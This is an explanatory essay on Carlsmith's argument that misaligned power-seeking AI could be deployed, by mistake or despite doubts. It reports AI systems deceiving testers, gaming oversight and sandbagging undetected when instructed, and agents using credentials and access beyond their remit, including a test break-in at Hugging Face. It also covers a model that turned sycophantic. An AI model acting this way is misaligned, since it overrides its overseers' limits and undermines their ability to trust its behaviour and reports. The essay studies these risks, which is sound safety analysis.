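# Carlsmith's deployment premise: why misaligned AI might be deployed unnoticed

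## What does the deployment premise say, and where does it sit in Carlsmith's argument?

The deployment premise is one step in an argument that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Earlier steps are that people will be able to build very capable AI systems, and that it will be hard to build ones that never seek power against their designers' wishes. The deployment premise is that people will use some of the faulty systems anyway.

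The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He made it public in April 2021 and released a preprint with a short update in June 2022. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), he announced an abridgement less than half as long. He intended it for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Oxford University Press published in September 2025. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

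### The six premises

Carlsmith starts from a broad picture. Human beings have remade much of the planet because they pursue goals intelligently, and building agents far more intelligent than humans is therefore dangerous, above all if those agents pursue the wrong goals. He then breaks the worry into six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build "APS systems", which are highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would bring them.
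2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in misaligned ways once in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together they will do more than, say, $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
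6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it. Premise 4, for instance, assumes that APS systems are feasible, that many people want them, and that safe ones are much harder to make. The damage threshold is in 2021 dollars and equals roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith told students at Harvard in March 2022 that he chose 2070 as a reminder that they would probably live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

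Premise 2 uses "incentives" in a wide sense, in which demand for what a product does can create incentives to make it with a property that nobody asked for. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, Carlsmith would say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one.

### What counts as misaligned power-seeking

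APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It does not have to excel at every such task, so the bar is lower than the one for "superintelligence".

Planning means using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not planning either, unless it produces the text to advance an objective of its own.

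Strategic awareness depends on how much of the world the system's model covers. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo is not strategically aware, because it models only the game of Go.

Carlsmith calls an AI's unintended behaviour misaligned only when it comes from a fault in the AI's objectives. Suppose a designer wants an AI to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudged a share price. The loss is unintended, but the behaviour isn't misaligned, because the AI was trying to do what the designer wanted. Misaligned behaviour can be highly competent. In the Harvard talk, Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a poor presentation with one who finds a clever way to steal the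 company's money; only the thief resembles a misaligned AI. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous test for telling bad objectives from other faults, and he relies on the intuitive distinction.

Much misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the AI is not trying to gain power over anyone. Its behaviour would count as misaligned power-seeking if it hacked into outside computers to improve its calculations, or resisted its operators when they tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects planning systems with faulty objectives to start behaving this way by default, since power helps with almost any objective.

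He then distinguishes two standards of safety, using "PS" for power-seeking. A fully PS-aligned system would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. A practically PS-aligned system does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. Suppose the grid controller would lock out its operators if it received a message saying they planned to replace it, but it never receives one. If nothing else it receives triggers such behavior, the controller is practically PS-aligned but not fully so.

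Carlsmith says that practical alignment is what ultimately matters, and designers have two ways of achieving it. They can widen the range of inputs on which the system behaves well, or they can keep it from receiving inputs outside that range. Practical alignment therefore depends on which inputs the system will actually receive. The same software could be practically aligned at one company and misaligned at another that exposes it to different inputs, so a developer deciding when to launch has to predict what those inputs will be.

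A system gets the opposite label, practically PS-misaligned, if it lapses on even one input, however minor the lapse. Carlsmith gives the example, which came from Ben Garfinkel, of a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions. Garfinkel later reviewed the report, and in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* he was unsure how mild a case could count and assumed some minimum level of seriousness. The definition sets no such minimum, but premise 4 does, through its trillion-dollar threshold. Many systems could therefore be technically misaligned without causing harm on the scale Carlsmith fears.

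### Why would anyone deploy an unsafe system?

By the end of section 4 of his report, Carlsmith has argued that alignment may well be hard. He opens section 5 by pointing out that this doesn't mean anyone will use misaligned systems. If engineers had never managed to build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would have stopped flying after the first few disasters, and there would be no steady stream of crashes. One would expect people to be more cautious when the possible failure is worse.

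Ordinary commerce seems to support this. In the Harvard talk, Carlsmith imagined a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cat as soon as it arrives. The maker would probably notice before selling any, and would otherwise recall the robots quickly. So if makers persistently failed to give household robots the right objectives, we should expect few profitable household robots and few harmed pets. Safety failures are also expensive for companies. Carlsmith puts the direct costs of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Developers have an even stronger reason not to release something that could kill them, such as an engineered virus.

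Carlsmith accepts most of this objection but thinks it deals with the wrong kind of system. A plane that crashes is useless, so making it commercially viable requires making it safe. An APS system, however, could do excellent work, behave well whenever anyone is watching, and still seek power in a situation it has not yet encountered. Carlsmith's central worry is that such systems will be much easier to build than systems that are safe in practice, and that the people in charge, given what they believe and stand to gain, will deploy them.

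Carlsmith concedes that he does not expect developers to release systems that visibly fail to do what they want, so his argument leaves out most of the crude malfunctions people associate with "unsafe AI." It concerns faults that stay hidden until after release, or that someone notices but decides to accept.

"Deployment" here means the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence in the real world, even if it does so through people who follow its advice. Carlsmith treats it as a single moment for simplicity, but acknowledges that it is often gradual. He gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which went first to a small group of users and then to a wider one through an interface that OpenAI still controlled. Premise 3 excludes what he calls unintentional deployment, in which a system breaks out of its test environment and gains influence that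 nobody meant to give it. Such an escape could do great harm, but it requires no decision to deploy and could happen with a system that nobody found attractive to deploy.

### Where deployment enters the premises

None of the six premises states outright that people will deploy misaligned systems. The claim is spread over premises 3 and 4.

On its face, Premise 3 compares two engineering tasks. The link to deployment comes at the end, where Carlsmith specifies that the misaligned systems are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". He adds in parentheses that these systems would be misaligned in use "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this". Without the condition that the systems be attractive to deploy, the premise would be close to trivial, because it is nearly always easier to build a thing than to build a safe version of it, as Carlsmith observes of planes, email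 programs and nuclear reactors.

The premise can fail in two ways. Aligned systems might turn out to be about as easy to build as misaligned ones. Or misaligned systems might be easy to build but so plainly bad that nobody wants them, like the planes that nobody would board. The plane puzzle is therefore an objection to the last clause of premise 3, not to the claim that alignment is difficult.

But a company can be tempted to deploy a system and still decide not to. Premise 4 begins with "deployed" systems, as though that decision had already been made, and covers what they do and how much damage follows. The decision to deploy therefore falls between premises 3 and 4, and Carlsmith addresses it in his comments on premise 4. He reasons that if premises 2 and 3 are true, developers are probably building misaligned systems that at least some people will be tempted to deploy, and the less responsible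 of those people will deploy them. So anyone who accepts premise 4 also accepts that deployment happens.

Carlsmith and his colleagues have not always put the deployment step in the same place. In the Harvard talk, Carlsmith explicitly moved it into the fourth premise, which became the claim that "we will, in fact, deploy misaligned systems" and that these will fail in serious ways. Open Philanthropy's questionnaire for reviewers instead put the question on premise 3 under the heading "Deployment", after a summary of the reasons people might release misaligned systems. The question on premise 4 came under "Correction", alongside humanity's chances of containing the damage. A reviewer who followed those headings would have considered deployment mainly as part of premise 3. When Carlsmith summarized the abridged report, he combined the steps and called it plausible that such systems "will end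 up deployed anyway, to catastrophic effect".

Anyone who assigns a probability to each premise can end up discounting the risk twice for the same reason. Carlsmith counts regulation and the threat of personal harm among his grounds for doubting premise 3, because they make a risky system less attractive. He also counts regulation and self-interest among his grounds for doubting premise 4, because they give people reason to prevent very large failures. This is legitimate as long as the second judgement is conditional on the first. A reader who has granted premise 3 has granted that misaligned systems remain attractive despite regulation, and should then ask only how much protection is left.

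### By mistake, or despite doubts

In Carlsmith's account, the decision to deploy an AI system depends on what the decision-makers believe about its alignment and which benefits and drawbacks they care about. A failure in either can lead them to deploy a misaligned system.

In deployment by mistake, the developers wrongly believe the system is safe enough. It may have deceived them during testing, or it may have behaved well throughout and then met a situation the tests had not covered. In deployment despite doubts, the developers know or suspect that the system will seek power in some circumstances, but they release it because the rewards look large, a rival may deploy one first, or they expect to contain any problems. Garfinkel's summary of the argument for Open Philanthropy separates these cases. One step concerns systems that seem benign enough for some people to feel comfortable using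 them, and the next concerns people who are "actually pretty unsure" and proceed regardless. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically in line with what he meant.

Only deployment by mistake is "unnoticed" in the ordinary sense. Premise 3 allows for both mistaken and knowing deployment, since the "even if" in its parenthesis implies that decision-makers will sometimes know the system is misaligned.

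Deployment despite doubts also fits the definitions slightly awkwardly. Misaligned behaviour is supposed to be unintended, and it is odd to call behaviour unintended when the designer fully expected it. In a footnote, Carlsmith chooses to count such behaviour as unintended though not unforeseen, and concedes that the choice "isn't particularly principled". It is still a sensible choice, because otherwise a developer could make a misaligned system count as aligned just by predicting its misconduct.

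In practice, some cases fall between deploying a misaligned system by mistake and deploying it knowingly. A manager who launches a product despite putting the chance of serious trouble at one in a hundred has a doubt, but doesn't really know of a fault. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Perfect tests would end deployment by mistake, but they wouldn't stop a developer from seeing a bad result and releasing the system anyway.

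## How could a power-seeking system pass its tests?

Carlsmith expects even careless developers to test a system at length before they release it, so he has to explain how a misaligned one could still be deployed by mistake. He gives three reasons. Developers pick systems by how they behave, without understanding how they work. Tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet in use. And a system that stands to gain from release has a motive to behave well beforehand.

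### Choosing systems by their results

Engineers make bridges and rockets reliable partly by understanding the physics and designing each part around it. Developers of machine learning systems, by contrast, choose an architecture, a size, a training process and a measure of success, and an automated search then adjusts the system until it scores well. The resulting system is largely a black box, so developers have to run experiments to learn what it knows or how it will act.

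Very different objectives can produce the same test scores. Suppose a company trains an AI to do science. It might get a system whose objective is to help its users, or one whose objective is to learn as much science as possible (an example from Carlsmith's replies to Open Philanthropy's reviewers). Both would do good work in the laboratory, but the second might resist anyone who tried to take away its equipment.

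Selection by testing can go wrong even when the system being tested has no intelligence. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his simulated organisms from multiplying too fast, so his program measured how fast each mutant multiplied in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop multiplying there. Ofria then randomised the test, and they evolved to pass it some of the time.

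Carlsmith expects progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. But developers don't need it to train bigger models, and they probably don't need it to sell them. He also doubts that it would be enough, since an agent much more capable than the people studying it might consider options they never would. He grants that experiment may have done more than theory to make some older technologies safe, and he would like to see case studies.

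### Inputs that the tests leave out

Carlsmith calls the situations in which a system would seek power "bad inputs". If developers include one in their tests, the system fails before deployment. He prefers failures at this stage because developers usually have better control of a system in the laboratory. Developers design some tests specifically to provoke such failures. They still have to notice them, because a system that misbehaves undetected in the laboratory will probably keep misbehaving after release.

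A system can also behave well in every test without deceiving anyone, then fail after release. It will meet new inputs and opportunities, and it may pick up new knowledge and abilities in use. The world also changes, partly because of what the system does. Better tests can reduce the difference between testing and real use but probably can't eliminate it, because having real influence is itself a new situation for the system.

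Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much test results can depend on the choice of inputs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its models the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted two vulnerable services outside the assignment, so that a model could cheat by attacking them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum effort and without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

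The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in a similar situation and got a different result. Its researchers simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra took malicious actions, including attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

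A developer who had run only the first test would have seen a rate of zero. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Astra tried to break into other people's systems to get the answer to an exercise, which comes close to power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. The testers caught the behaviour, and all the targets were simulated.

### Behaving well in order to get released

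If a system has long-term aims that its developers don't share, more influence could help it pursue them, and being released would give it more influence. Carlsmith argues that a sufficiently aware system would understand what testers want to see and show them that. Planes and power stations can be dangerous, but they don't try to look safer than they are. The closest comparison he finds is computer security, where defenders have to anticipate an intelligent opponent.

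Carlsmith expects the first attempts at deception to be clumsy, like children's lies. Catching those wouldn't prepare developers for a system that is much cleverer than they are. As systems get better at predicting what people will detect, open misbehaviour should become rarer even if the underlying objectives have not improved, and developers could mistake this for progress. The clumsy period might also be short. Carlsmith suggests that a system may need much the same awareness to see the benefits of power as it needs to avoid getting caught.

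Corrections can add to the false reassurance. Carlsmith warns that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. The training might even help the system learn which lies those are.

Much simpler systems have learned to deceive without anyone intending it. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Mike Lewis and colleagues trained programs to bargain. Some learned to feign interest in an item they didn't value so they could give it up later as a compromise. The deception served only to get a better deal, and the researchers noticed it.

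### What a passed test is worth

Passing the tests can be weak evidence that a system is aligned, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 candidate systems are aligned and the other 200 would seek power after release. The tests are slightly too strict and pass 760 of the aligned systems.

If the misaligned systems mostly behave badly under testing, perhaps only 60 of them pass. Then 60 of the 820 systems that pass are misaligned, so testing has cut the developer's risk from 20% to about 7%. But if the misaligned systems mostly behave well under testing and 180 pass, then 180 of the 940 that pass are misaligned, and the risk has only fallen to about 19%.

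The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that a misaligned system passes ÷ chance that an aligned system passes)

In the second case the fraction is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds hardly change. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a system that recognises one of them will probably recognise the others. Developers need tests that misaligned systems are more likely to fail.

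Nobody knows the true pass rates for real models. A misaligned system would presumably pass more often if it could tell it was being tested, so signs of such awareness matter. OpenAI looked for these signs when it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra or Sol producing the last turn and another model simulating the software tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's did in 2.8%.

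In the same exercise, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. For example, Astra used a secret credential without asking and gave an automated helper wider permissions than it needed. In these cases Astra took a little extra access to finish a job, and OpenAI saw no sign of a broader misaligned plan. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model said it suspected a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The suspicion that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though suspicion they didn't express might.

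Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models did, so the true rate of awareness may be higher. It also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, thought this awareness made its own tests less useful. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being aligned, even if it wasn't faking.

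However, a system that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes attacked anyway. A system carefully hiding its aims would have held back. The institute could not tell how much the suspicion influenced Astra's behaviour.

### Could a deception last for years?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy in 2021, thought that the case for catastrophe depended heavily on deception and found the deception implausible. A system would have to look harmless throughout training, extensive testing, and years of use while people gave it more and more control. Rival countries would have to trust the same or similar systems with their armed forces. He thought this would take extremely advanced long-range planning and require many AIs to deceive people together from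 the start, with plenty of chances for one to slip up or turn on the others.

In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith said he expects AIs to take much of their power, for instance by copying themselves onto outside computers, and he thinks people may fail to correct every such incident. He said he wasn't imagining a single system that fools everybody until they give it control of the world. The systems wouldn't have to conspire, because if nobody has worked out how to align them, many could be misaligned for the same reason and each could deceive people on its own. He argued that once a system seeks power and cares about the longer term, deception follows fairly directly.

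This reply is strong enough to defend the deployment premise. To be released by mistake, a system only has to behave well until someone approves it, while the kind of takeover Aschenbrenner describes might require years of deception. Aschenbrenner's doubts are a stronger objection to the later premises, which concern what happens once systems are in use.

In the report, Carlsmith concedes that deception is "a fairly specific behavior". The system has to care about what happens after the test, gain enough from release to make the pretence worthwhile, and avoid detection by developers who are watching for it. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment unless the system deceives successfully. So most faulty systems may never reach a release decision, and deployment by mistake depends on the ones that do.

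### Could training remove the urge to seek power?

Garfinkel largely agreed with Carlsmith about deployment but questioned an earlier step, suggesting that developers might simply be able to train power-seeking away. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he imagined a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on makes vastly more journeys possible, so it would help with nearly any goal the car might have, much as power would. Yet people could teach the car to leave its engine off by giving it negative feedback whenever it turned the engine on. Finer control over its speed would multiply the possible journeys again without making the training any harder.

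Real systems face more varied temptations, and what they learn about some may not carry over to others. Garfinkel gave the example of an AI that learns to avoid doors marked "EXIT" in green paint and then walks through one marked in red. But he thought it would take an enormous failure of this kind for a system to try to conquer the world after its trainers had consistently penalised violence and coercion. He expected that it would first make clumsy and alarming attempts, which the trainers would notice.

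Garfinkel compared planes with trousers. Anyone can make exploding trousers by putting gunpowder in the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers produces exploding ones by accident. Crashing is a much more natural way for a plane to fail. He thought it an open question where between these two cases an AI that kills everyone would fall.

Carlsmith liked the example and called direct penalties one of his main sources of optimism, but he thought it would be hard to define what to penalise. A system that had learned not to kill people might freeze them instead, and developers want some mild kinds of power-seeking, such as gathering useful information. In his reply to Garfinkel, he worried more that trainers would reward good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. A system that can plan might work out that it should behave now and seize power later, so the trainers would never see clumsy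 attempts that they could penalise. Garfinkel agreed that planning makes this more plausible. Carlsmith admitted that it is "a pretty specific kind of story", but said he would feel much better if he could rule it out.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports both Garfinkel and Carlsmith. OpenAI penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, but it did not model any training exercises on its test with the planted services. Astra's clean result on that test suggests that the training generalised, as Garfinkel would hope, though the UK institute's results suggest that it did so incompletely. These results cannot settle Carlsmith's greater worry, because a system that was waiting for a better chance to seek power would also produce good results.

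In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that some bad goals will probably escape detection, but objects that undetected faults need not be dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly threaten humanity. Thorstad wants an argument that the hidden faults would be severe enough to make an AI accept humanity's permanent disempowerment.

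That demand is fair, and nothing in the tests of Astra comes close to meeting it. Thorstad's own evidence is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Carlsmith expects a deceptive system to know how people want it to behave, so a good answer is limited evidence about its objectives.

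### Harm before anyone decides to deploy

Carlsmith prefers that failures happen early, which assumes that the laboratory is the safer place for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the incident centered on difficult problems from a set of hacking exercises that it later used to test Astra. The company has since begun to study how agents with separate tasks find one another and coordinate. In a sample of runs on problems very similar to those in the incident, Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of runs, and Astra did so in under 4%.

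OpenAI failed to stop the agents before they reached a real target. The break-in resembles the unintentional deployment that premise 3 leaves out, and it also comes close to Carlsmith's idea of power-seeking. The agents took access that nobody had given them, like his imaginary grid controller that hacks into outside computers to improve its calculations. But OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehaviour mainly to overeagerness to finish a task and a loose reading of instructions, which doesn't suggest that the agents were trying to get released.

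OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that, based on later testing, it believed the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the agents had more freedom in the test than they would have had in deployment, the reverse of what Carlsmith assumed. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more tightly and begun monitoring all of Astra's tool use. It also runs alignment tests that can block its own staff from using a model.

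The break-in supports premise 3 only indirectly. Carlsmith calls early failures like this "warning shots". He thinks they should worry people a good deal, but that they also give researchers time to respond.

### Looking for motives

Good behaviour can have bad motives, so developers want evidence about a model's motives. Much of the evidence they have comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this reasoning, but it reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection. The tests did not show whether it would do so without instruction.

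The company also searched the chain of thought for what it calls oversight gaming. A model does this when it reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. It might leave the planted services alone because it has guessed they are a trap. Astra showed more oversight gaming than Sol in some tests and less in others. The method finds only reasoning that a model writes down, and it can't prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

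A model can game oversight without wanting power, but such gaming makes good scores harder to interpret. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra when both ran at maximum effort. That is encouraging if Astra would be just as honest when it saw no sign of a test, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it would.

Interpretability could in principle check a model without relying on what it writes or does, but for now it offers limited help with a release decision. Thorstad, who rejects the argument from power-seeking, agrees that current systems remain difficult to interpret. OpenAI concluded from its work on Astra that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, as calling the ability to monitor a model's reasoning a core part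 of the company's safety strategy that "has no good substitute now".

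## Why would developers deploy a system they have doubts about?

Developers who can't verify a model's motives still have to decide whether to release it. Carlsmith treats this decision as a weighing of benefits against drawbacks. He imagines the people in charge as a single decision-maker, supposes that the system is misaligned, and asks what could lead them to deploy it anyway.

### How the decision works

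The decision-makers start with a belief about how likely the system is to be misaligned. That belief depends on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are, and how well they can predict the situations the system will meet. Deception by the system can distort the belief, as can their own inexperience or poor reasoning.

The decision-makers then consider what they stand to gain. If the system is aligned, deploying it could bring profit, prestige, power for a company or country, or progress on problems such as disease. It could also keep them level with a competitor or stop somebody else from deploying first. Some of these benefits arrive even if the system is misaligned, because it can earn money before it starts seeking power. The decision-makers may also expect any misbehaviour to be rare, minor or easy to contain.

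But an unsafe product may sell badly, and harm can lead to lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation. The decision-makers may also fear for themselves and their families, or care about everyone else. They weight each gain and loss by its probability, then compare the total with the totals for alternatives such as running more tests, retraining the system or scrapping it. Carlsmith calls this a toy model and doesn't assume anyone has to do the calculation explicitly.

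Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a developer gains 10 from deploying an aligned system. A misaligned one brings in 5 in the short term and then costs the developer 50. If p is the chance of misalignment, then:

expected gain = 10 × (1 − p) + (5 − 50) × p = 10 − 55p

Deploying has a higher expected value than doing nothing as long as p is below 10 ÷ 55, or about 18%. A developer could therefore put the risk at 10%, have serious doubts, and still expect to gain by deploying.

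Weak tests make the mistake easier. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate systems, the risk after a system passed was 7% with good tests and 19% with poor ones. A developer who mistook the poor tests for good ones would expect a gain of about 6, when the true expected value was a small loss.

A developer with doubts could also wait and test the system further. At a risk of 15%, deploying immediately is worth 1.75. A perfect test would let the developer release the system only if it was aligned, which is worth 8.5 before subtracting any losses from testing and delay. Testing is therefore the better choice if those losses are below 6.75. Doubt alone is a poor reason to deploy. The developer also needs to believe that waiting would lose a lot of value or that further tests would reveal little.

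### Costs that fall on other people

So far the developer has counted only its own losses. If a failure would cause society a loss of 5,000 and the developer had to bear all of it, deploying would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 0.2%. Between 0.2% and 18%, deploying benefits the developer on average but leaves society as a whole worse off. At 10%, for instance, the developer expects to gain 4.5, while the overall expected loss is about 490.

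Economists call such a cost an externality, and Carlsmith compares it to the damage from carbon emissions, most of which falls on people other than the emitter. He sees an important difference in that a large enough AI failure could kill the people who caused it, perhaps quickly, whereas emitters rarely suffer much from their own emissions.

Self-preservation deters developers less than one might expect, because a single deployment may add very little to the total danger. Carlsmith also notes that people have knowingly risked death for glory, military victory, an ideology or a scientific discovery. He expects some people to accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death or disempowerment if the rewards look large enough.

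### Rivals

Competition makes waiting less attractive. Suppose a rival will deploy first if the developer waits, and the developer will then lose 10. Deploying is now the better choice whenever its expected outcome is better than a loss of 10, so the highest risk the developer will accept rises from 18% to about 36%, even though the system is no safer.

If one developer cuts safety work to compete, a rival may respond by cutting its own, which puts more pressure on the first developer. Carlsmith describes this as a possible feedback loop in which everyone either takes more risk or drops out. A developer might release a system that fails its own standards because it expects competitors to release something worse. If the cautious developers refuse to speed up, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

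More developers will probably become able to build APS systems over time, and they will differ in judgement, values and the laws they live under. Even if most are careful, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overvalued the prize.

Small risks also add up. Suppose developers deploy fifty systems, each with a 2% chance of serious failure. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If they are fully correlated, so that all the systems fail or none do, the chance stays at 2%. The expected number of failures is one either way, but in the correlated case all fifty failures would happen together, which could be much harder to survive.

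Real risks probably lie between these extremes. Carlsmith described a shared cause of misalignment to Open Philanthropy's reviewer Leopold Aschenbrenner, namely a general ignorance of how to align APS systems. This ignorance would make the risks more correlated.

An anonymous reviewer, whom Carlsmith identifies in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* as a software engineer on an AI research team, thought the climate comparison was misleading because nearly anyone can emit carbon, while far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems. This is a good objection to picturing thousands of reckless developers, and a small group should find it easier to agree on limits. But it does less to weaken the arithmetic, which counts deployments, because a few companies can release many models and each customer may expose the same model to different inputs.

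### The pull of usefulness

Carlsmith thinks misaligned systems will get deployed largely because they will have shown how useful they are. He asks the reader to imagine that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than human beings. The chimps live in a laboratory and will design vaccines, cure cancers and plan military campaigns if they get the right food and entertainment in return. But they don't care about helping people, and they would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment.

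Keeping the chimps in the laboratory would become harder with every crisis. In a pandemic, people would want the vaccine the chimps could develop. A candidate who refused the chimps' advice might lose to one who took it, and companies and armies would face the same choice. As more people used the chimps, the chimps would have more opportunities to take power, even if they had cooperated sincerely at first.

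Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that some of the chimps in the analogy might deceive people, but that they could also gain a great deal of power just by being profitable to users who knew the danger. The analogy therefore supports the claim that developers might deploy a system they have doubts about, even if deception is rare.

Ben Garfinkel, one of the report's more sceptical readers, told Open Philanthropy that he especially liked the chimp analogy and that it had "helped to move me a bit". He said that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part of the report. He still doubted that developers would find power-seeking hard to avoid. The analogy can't settle that doubt, because the chimps' willingness to seize power is one of its premises.

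### Reasons to expect more caution

Companies do face large penalties for dangerous products, as Boeing did after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. (Carlsmith dates the crashes to 2017, but they happened in October 2018 and March 2019.) But the penalties came too late to prevent the deaths. Boeing had developed the plane under pressure from a competing Airbus model, airlines kept flying it for more than four months after the first crash, and regulators grounded it worldwide only after the second.

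Carlsmith concedes that companies often compete without abandoning safety. Drug companies, for example, race to reach the market first, but regulation, legal liability and customers' demands may stop their standards from falling too far. He concludes that we can't use abstract models of a race to predict what will happen in a particular industry. But the comparison with drug companies is encouraging only if AI has similar protections. A drug company normally needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, whereas the European Union's AI Act doesn't require official approval before a company releases a general-purpose model.

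Aschenbrenner thought that society was far too cautious about new technology. American authorities had suspended the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. In 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, although he thought they could have brought a vaccine forward by six months or more and given the first country to run them a huge advantage. He expected people to treat AI with similar caution and to take extraordinary steps to shut down systems that went wrong.

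Carlsmith agreed that this was worth remembering but pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it. People have accepted a risk of disaster from this research for benefits much less certain than a vaccine's. The pandemic also provides a counterexample to Aschenbrenner. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trials that other countries were waiting for. Carlsmith expects a world with many actors to behave similarly, with some going ahead even when most are cautious.

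Aschenbrenner also expected that the misaligned systems people did deploy would be only subtly misaligned, such as an AI that pursued economic growth and neglected opera. Carlsmith thought this overestimated how much control people would have. He thought they could lose power to systems they badly wanted to stop, and that even a small fault in an AI's objectives could matter a great deal once a very capable system pursued them.

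Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the report, thought the discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and gave too little attention to bias. Carlsmith's model allows for bias by including the quality of decision-makers' reasoning, but it doesn't explain which errors to expect. Developers may not even have an overall estimate of the risk. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* credits Meta for combining its evidence on its Muse Spark model into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. The documents xAI and OpenAI published for Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 compare poorly on this point.

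### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers were uneasy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' vague concern and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

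The update was attractive partly because of its fault. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which probably made the model more agreeable. It then relied on users' approval in deciding to launch. This also fits Nanda's criticism, because the decision depended on how people weighed different kinds of evidence, and OpenAI doesn't mention a competitor forcing it to launch.

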